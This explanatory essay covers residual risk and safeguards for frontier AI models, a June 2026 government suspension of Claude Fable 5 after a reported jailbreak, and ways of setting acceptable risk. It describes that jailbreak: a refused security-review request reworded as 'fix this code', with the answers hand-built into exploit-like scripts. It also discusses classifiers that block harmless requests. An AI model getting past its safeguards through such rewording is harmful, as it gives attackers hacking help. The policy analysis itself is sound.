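# Acceptable residual risk in frontier AI: when a required safeguard is said to ask too much

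## What residual risk is and why AI safeguards always leave some

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how industries such as aerospace, car-making and nuclear power argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, which is a weaker claim than saying nothing can go wrong.

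The same idea now applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these models can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon as well as with ordinary work, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. No safeguard so far stops all misuse, so each release leaves some risk, and someone has to decide whether that risk is low enough. That decision became a public dispute in June 2026, after researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5. The US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

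### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Residual risk is the "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means whatever the organisation did to reduce the probability or the consequences.

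ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, contains nearly the same definition. The two international standards bodies wrote it for the committees that draft product safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product in this sense still has some risk. Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC warn that the public understands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise standards writers to avoid the word where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because a buyer may take "safety" as a promise.

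Neither document gives a number for the tolerable level of risk, and NIST says outright that its framework does not prescribe one. NIST says that laws, industry norms, communities and policymakers can all influence the level, and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guideline exists. European law has a similar gap. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable without fully settling how they should judge it.

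In the American framework, NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire, since some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources. The same section says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage those risks sufficiently. In a dispute over safeguards, a developer will tend to quote the first passage and a regulator the second. The passages don't conflict, because the first is about zero risk and the second is about unacceptable risk, but applying them requires knowing at what point risk becomes unacceptable.

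Van Lier and colleagues, who write about robots that keep learning after release, reject the argument that a risk must be acceptable if nobody can avoid it. Their playground example applies well beyond robots. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can limit the height of the fall and soften the ground. Parents can still ask how often children fall, which parts of the playground cause the serious injuries, and whether a further precaution was feasible. On this view, a low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm, but a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair.

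### The layers a request passes through

ISO/IEC rank designing the hazard out first among the ways of reducing risk, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last. Protection built into the product tends to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated".

Most safeguards on a frontier model are guards in this sense. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of its safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Fable 5 therefore has the same underlying ability to carry out cyberattacks as Mythos 5, but its guards restrict the use of that ability.

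A request first meets an access check, which decides who may use a model at all, or use it with fewer restrictions. For example, the partners with access to Mythos 5 defend critical software. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that the first, small group of users of OpenAI's model Astra would include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity. An access check fails if a vetted user turns out to be hostile or loses control of an account, and it offers little protection once a model is open to everyone.

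The next safeguard is refusal training, which uses examples to teach the model to turn down requests that the developer considers dangerous. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Ben Hayum explains that a model only approximates the boundary between what it should answer and what it should refuse. Better training data improves the approximation, but no model generalises perfectly, so it still misclassifies some requests.

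Refusal also depends on the same model that a user is trying to persuade, so a separate check is useful. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, provide one by monitoring requests and answers and blocking those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic describes a two-stage check for hacking requests to Fable 5. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic had already used a two-stage design to reduce computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers raised those costs by 23.7%, while the newer generation adds about 1%.

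The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. They can also cut an answer off halfway. In one test, where the model had to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic found that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but often well into the task, after an average of 27 turns.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, a system can send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked biology questions currently go to Claude Opus 5, blocked requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Fallback gives an attacker less help while still giving an innocent user an answer, although the weaker model has its own safeguards and may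 block the request again. Some requests, such as attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, get no fallback.

The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even for most business customers who normally have nothing stored, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Each question in a state espionage campaign, for example, may look like ordinary work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can do so in some cases, such as when automated systems flag something. Log review can catch a campaign in its second week even if the first week looked innocent, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

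OpenAI uses much the same layers. Its *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

### Why developers combine layers, and the two ways a layer fails

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. In an invented example, three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual analogy, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in another.

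Real layers do worse than that because their misses are related and attackers can try again. Wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put sophisticated attackers' chance of success within ten attempts at around half. If those attempts were independent, a defence that stops about 93% of attempts would produce that result. The figure is a year old and the best defences have improved since, but a success rate per attempt is still of little use unless one knows how many attempts an attacker gets.

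A safeguard fails when it lets a harmful request through (a false negative) or blocks a harmless one (a false positive). Adding layers of safeguards reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 3%.

The Anthropic system card reports how often Fable 5 made both errors when tested in seven languages on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model gave some help with about 3.1% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.01% of the harmless ones. In the claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, it gave some help with only about 1.5% of the harmful prompts but refused 0.49% of the harmless ones.

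Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon went through normally.

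The trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones can improve. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on more carefully written rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content. It attributes the drop in fallbacks to the classifier's improved ability to tell harmless questions from risky ones.

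### Dual use

Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve either purpose. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist could type the same question about those components as someone planning a poisoning, and a classifier has little besides the text to distinguish them.

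Dual use also explains why developers rely so heavily on guards, although engineers prefer to design hazards out. A model that knew nothing about toxins would be safer but of little use for developing drugs inspired by them, such as captopril. Access checks can help because they provide information about the person asking that the request does not contain.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much forbidden content they unlock. Suppose a cooking assistant is forbidden to discuss desserts. A narrow jailbreak might get it to give a recipe for lemon tart and at most one or two others. A universal jailbreak uses the same technique to get any dessert recipe the user asks for.

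There is no settled definition of how much a jailbreak must unblock to count as "universal". Anthropic, in testing safeguards against hacking, defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. CNAS proposes a scale with three steps: a single prompt, many prompts in one domain, and many prompts across several domains. A jailbreak that unblocked every cyber task but nothing in biology would be universal by Anthropic's definition but reach only the middle step of the CNAS scale.

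Anthropic also separates out minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin or sometimes ambiguous requests, never the core harmful behaviour. It rates narrow jailbreaks that do reach something harmful as typically low to moderate in severity, because the attacker gains so little from each. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but a narrow jailbreak that yielded a working weapon design would matter far more than a universal one that unlocked only harmless content. CNAS therefore proposes scoring the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks separately from its breadth.

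Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model. At launch, it expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, with quick repairs if a universal jailbreak became public. This describes residual risk in terms of an attacker's time and skill, but leaves open whether several days is long enough.

### Three questions in any dispute over a safeguard

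A dispute over a required safeguard raises three questions. How much risk remains with the safeguards already in place? How much risk is tolerable? What techniques and how much money would it take to reduce the risk further, and how many harmless requests would be blocked as a result?

People easily confuse these questions. Finding a jailbreak helps answer the first question, but it doesn't by itself show that the remaining risk is too high. The claim that no developer can block every jailbreak is relevant to the third question, not evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

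## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday night both were offline worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Officials and people close to the company, speaking to reporters mostly anonymously, disagree about what the government asked Anthropic to do, which matters because a developer might be able to meet one version of the demand and not another.

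### From release to shutdown

A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting powerful AI models. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release. Several people told Fox Business that officials had made it clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

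Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers wrote a report on what they considered a jailbreak. Anthropic later showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked three Claude models to look for security problems in it. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then changed the request to "fix this code", which worked. They turned the answers by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works. Such scripts often have to trigger the flaw to show that the repair has removed it, so they can look a lot like attacks.

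Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak and that the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent about it the same day and said that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's, were a worry.

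Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon may not have tested the model entirely on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

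Officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and held several tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the effort as frantic. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

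Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its main sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. US export rules count giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

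Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the letter. The jailbreak set off the order, but his stated concern was who might gain the models' abilities, not the quality of the safeguards as such.

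### Eighteen days of talks

On 14 June, security executives and researchers sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the controls. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that more than 100 people signed it, including some from Adobe and Nvidia. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. They also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future.

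Senior Anthropic technical staff had reached Washington by then, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. Reuters' source said that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined the meeting. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the two sides had reached an impasse, and the controls were still in place.

The mood changed later that week. Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the two sides were developing a framework to grade the severity of security flaws in new models and guide decisions about when the government should step in. On 19 June, a week after the order, Axios posted an interview in which Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (covered in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

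Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, because an access check limited it to users the government had approved. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

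A day later most agencies had cleared Fable 5, but Axios' *Scoop* on the model's expected return reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to agree. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some pages still date the return to 18 June, an error that Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects in its own earlier report.

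### What the government demanded

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and used to be the administration's AI czar, gave the clearest public statement of the demand. He wrote on X on 13 June that officials had asked Amodei either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which Sacks presents the account as what "I believe to be true" after talking to people inside and outside government. His account is therefore at least partly second-hand.

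A developer can usually meet a demand to fix one known technique, and Anthropic eventually did. But if the Anthropic source is right that the company had 90 minutes and no details, nobody could have built and tested a repair in time, and "fix or withdraw" in effect meant "withdraw". A developer can always withdraw a model, so the objection has to be that the jailbreak did not justify withdrawal, rather than that the demand was impossible.

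Unnamed officials described the demand in other ways. One told Fox Business that talks were under way about fixing the "vulnerabilities" in Fable 5. That could mean the findings in Amazon's report or every way past the safeguards, and only the first job could be finished. Herrera and Nolan, who cite press accounts and name no official, report a stricter demand, that Anthropic had to create guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can meet that demand.

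According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the order, another official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met this condition by improving Fable 5's safeguards. But the condition would end once that work was done, and it would not require perfect safeguards from anyone.

Some people close to the talks doubted that the dispute was mainly technical. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that if jailbreak-proof models proved impossible, an "attitude fix" might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Companies cannot test whether a model meets a standard that depends on how people feel.

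A duty to keep testing models and report the findings would be much easier to meet than a requirement that no jailbreak succeed, because it requires effort and openness rather than a particular result. Anthropic accepted duties of this kind in the settlement.

### The government's case

The government's argument starts from Anthropic's own repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with added safeguards. Sacks described the jailbreak as a way past the guardrails that keep users of the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and argued that a jailbreak that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

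This reasoning also explains why officials acted against only one company. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, whether a jailbreak is tolerable depends on how much harm the model could do once its safeguards fail, so the same jailbreak may be acceptable on a weaker model but not on Fable 5.

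That argument holds only if the jailbreak reached the dangerous abilities, and the public evidence that it did is weak. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities. Moussouris's description of the Amazon report doesn't fit that claim, and neither do Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models did the same tasks. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and neither Axios nor Fox Business describes what the other five companies found, which may have been worse.

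The second part of the case was Anthropic's conduct. One official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. Another told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

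A regulator can reasonably care about this, because every model will have some jailbreaks and the residual risk depends partly on how quickly the developer responds to a new one. Officials who expect a slow response have grounds for being stricter about the model itself. But sources close to Anthropic say that it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be honest, since a company that spends an urgent call explaining why a finding is minor may well sound as if it is refusing.

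Trust was already poor before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Project Glasswing, through which selected partners use Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, Amazon's finding may have strengthened a case the agency was already making. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

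The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access, but later summaries of its report differ on how. In Nolan's summary, the group may have used the jailbreak Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware mentions only access to Mythos. Nolan adds that Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

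Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In July, he gave a House committee the fullest account of the order from a named official with direct responsibility. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to.

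### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, makes three arguments. The first is that the finding was minor. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

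Anthropic's 30 June account adds that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Either the earlier statement left this out or Anthropic did not yet know it. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so the addition may not change the level of danger. Still, "fix any software flaws" was milder than the full description.

Anthropic's second argument is that it had taken as much care as anyone could reasonably ask. Before release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It had not promised that the safeguards would be perfect at launch. A source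 close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected. Anthropic itself said it had received explicit approval.

Third, Anthropic disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak should be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

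Every safeguard now in use has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough for a recall, every model would be due for recall. This is an argument against requiring guardrails that no one can ever get past, and against withdrawing a model whenever someone does. It is not an argument against requiring developers to fix a reported jailbreak within a reasonable time, since companies could keep releasing models under that rule. The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether the model stayed online during the repair. If each new jailbreak meant two weeks offline, a model with frequent new jailbreaks might hardly be available at all.

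The official's claim that only Mythos-level models were a threat is a partial answer, because weaker models would escape such a standard. But the answer gets weaker as more companies reach that level, because the standard then exempts fewer new frontier models. OpenAI was already part of a similar process. When the government allowed a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

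Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Anthropic's 12 June statement says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Some people who favour tighter rules agreed. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules and consistent standards.

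Critics described the order in terms of varying strength. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) attributes the word "disproportionate" to Anthropic. Moussouris called the order "heavy-handed and hasty", and Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish". Anthropic's statement uses "overly broad" to describe Fable 5's own safeguards, not the order, and Anthropic says many users had complained about those safeguards.

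### What each side gave up in the settlement

The technical part of the settlement was a new safety classifier. Anthropic worked closely with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

The figure covers one technique and does not measure jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Even for that technique, a small failure rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

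Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. The first claim looks too strong given the 99% figure. The second has held up better, since Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

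According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because they were in place when Lutnick sent the letter, and Kessler attributed the government's assessments to CAISI. But the praise comes from Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. It also does not strictly contradict Lutnick's order, because very strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model with Mythos's abilities.

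Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers.
2. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also show officials its reports on threats before publishing them.
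3. It will set up dedicated teams for joint research on AI security and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of this was new. The larger concession was probably the classifier. Anthropic blocked the technique and accepted more false positives, even though it still maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and no ability unique to Mythos.

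The government let Fable 5 return without bypass-proof guardrails, which was a bigger concession than it had seemed willing to make in mid-June. Anthropic was still saying publicly that more jailbreaks would turn up, so in practice officials accepted some residual risk. They did not say how much, or which change had persuaded them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick referring only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and to two weeks of work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

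The government kept the power it had used. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. It had also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because, it said, governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

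## Ways of stating how much risk is acceptable

A standard for when a government should act on a jailbreak needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for how much residual risk is tolerable. Regulators and developers have four main options. They can forbid any failure, set a numerical limit on risk, require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or tie safeguards to what a model can do.

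A hypothetical case helps to compare them. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a model contributes to a catastrophe costing $10 billion, about the White House's estimate for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The developer could halve that chance with an extra safeguard costing $5 million a year. Must it add the safeguard, and would the answer change if the yearly chance were 1 in 100?

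### No failure allowed

The strictest rule is that the harm must never happen. One advantage is that nobody needs to estimate a probability, because a single counterexample shows that the rule has not been met. Another is that a company cannot excuse a failure by saying that safety was too expensive.

A law can set the acceptable risk at zero. In the Delaney Clause of 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, even in tiny doses. Chemists then learned to detect smaller and smaller traces, so the clause came to cover substances whose risk was negligible. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from it. In June 2026, some press accounts said the government was demanding AI guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that also allows no exceptions.

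In the invented case, this rule forbids release at either probability. It therefore gives the developer no reason to buy the extra safeguard, which would reduce the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The rule's main weakness when nobody can reach zero is that it treats a careful developer and a careless one alike. The only way to comply is to withdraw the product. This may be right for a food colouring, which people can easily do without. Whether it is right for a frontier model depends on how much people would lose without the model.

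A milder version is easier to meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A layered system can meet this goal even though every layer sometimes fails. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be that bypassing one safeguard, such as refusal training, must not be enough to obtain dangerous help, because a classifier or an access check can still block it.

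### A numerical ceiling

A numerical ceiling fixes the highest probability of harm that a regulator will accept. The best-known figures come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which developed them for nuclear power stations and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They refer to one person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year. For members of the public, HSE regards a chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a chance below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Its upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A risk between the upper and lower limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

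Aviation applies risk ceilings to equipment instead of people. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per operating hour for safety-critical functions such as flight control.

The unit matters a great deal, because a limit on individual risk can fail to restrict the risk of a catastrophe at all. Suppose the $10 billion catastrophe would kill 1,000 people at random in a country of 300 million. Even if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 100, each resident's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 30 million, far below HSE's lower figure. The model is therefore broadly acceptable by this measure at both probabilities.

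HSE therefore proposed a separate limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented catastrophe would be within that limit at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 100. The extra safeguard would only reduce the higher risk to 1 in 200, which is still far too high. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates British nuclear sites, has a stricter upper figure of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more, so the milder version of the case is well below HSE's proposed limit but exactly at the nuclear regulator's. Both regulators have published their figures, so anyone can compare them.

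A ceiling on risk is only as useful as the risk estimate compared with it. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails because they can test many copies and consult decades of records, and because normally nobody is trying to make the part fail. Jailbreak risk is harder to estimate because attackers search for inputs on which a safeguard fails and share what they find.

### As low as reasonably practicable

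British safety law relies heavily on a third rule, that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its classic statement comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal found against the Board because the question was whether this particular roadway needed shoring up.

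Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a computation in which the employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer may omit a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove that it is. The rule deliberately favours safety, because a sacrifice that only slightly outweighs the risk does not justify omitting the measure.

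The reasoning applies fairly well to jailbreaks. A developer may be right that it cannot block every jailbreak, as the Board was right about its roadways, and still have a duty to block the particular one it faces.

In the invented case, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The safeguard would halve that loss, saving $50,000 a year, but it costs $5 million. That is a hundred times the saving, which is grossly disproportionate, so the developer may leave the safeguard out. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 million a year and the same safeguard would save $50 million a year, ten times what it costs, so the developer would have to add it.

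The safeguard's cost equals its benefit at a chance of 1 in 1,000. The duty also applies at lower chances, down to a limit that depends on what counts as "gross" disproportion. HSE has never fixed a ratio, but its guidance mentions figures from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. These ranged from a factor of two when the risk to the public was low to a factor of ten when it was high. The developer must therefore buy the safeguard if the chance is at least 1 in 2,000 under a factor of two, or at least 1 in 10,000 under a factor of ten.

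So the verdict depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. Two careful analysts' estimates for an attack that has never happened could easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, which in this case is enough to reverse the answer. No other number in the calculation matters as much. The developer knows fairly well what the safeguard costs, and raising the loss from $10 billion to $20 billion would only double the result.

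The burden of proof partly makes up for this. Under *Edwards*, a developer that says nobody can know the probability has not shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so the uncertainty counts against the developer. But if courts or regulators applied this without limit, developers would have to adopt every safeguard against any harm that nobody can quantify, and ALARP would become almost as demanding as a ban on failure.

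ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe is 1 in 100, the developer adds the safeguard, which lowers the chance to 1 in 200. If no further measure is reasonably practicable, ALARP alone allows the developer to continue at that level of risk. HSE therefore combines ALARP with a ceiling, above which the high cost of a safeguard doesn't justify continuing without it.

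### A capability threshold that triggers safeguards

Frontier developers mostly use a rule that doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. They define dangerous capabilities in advance, test each new model for them, and add a set of safeguards if the model has them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* proposed an early version of this approach, in which developers would specify risk thresholds, commit to particular mitigations at each, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were not in place.

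Capability thresholds are appealing because testers can measure what a model can do much more easily than they can estimate how often someone will misuse it. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, a test can show this before release. A threshold also gives the developer time to prepare, since the developer can often see a model approaching it.

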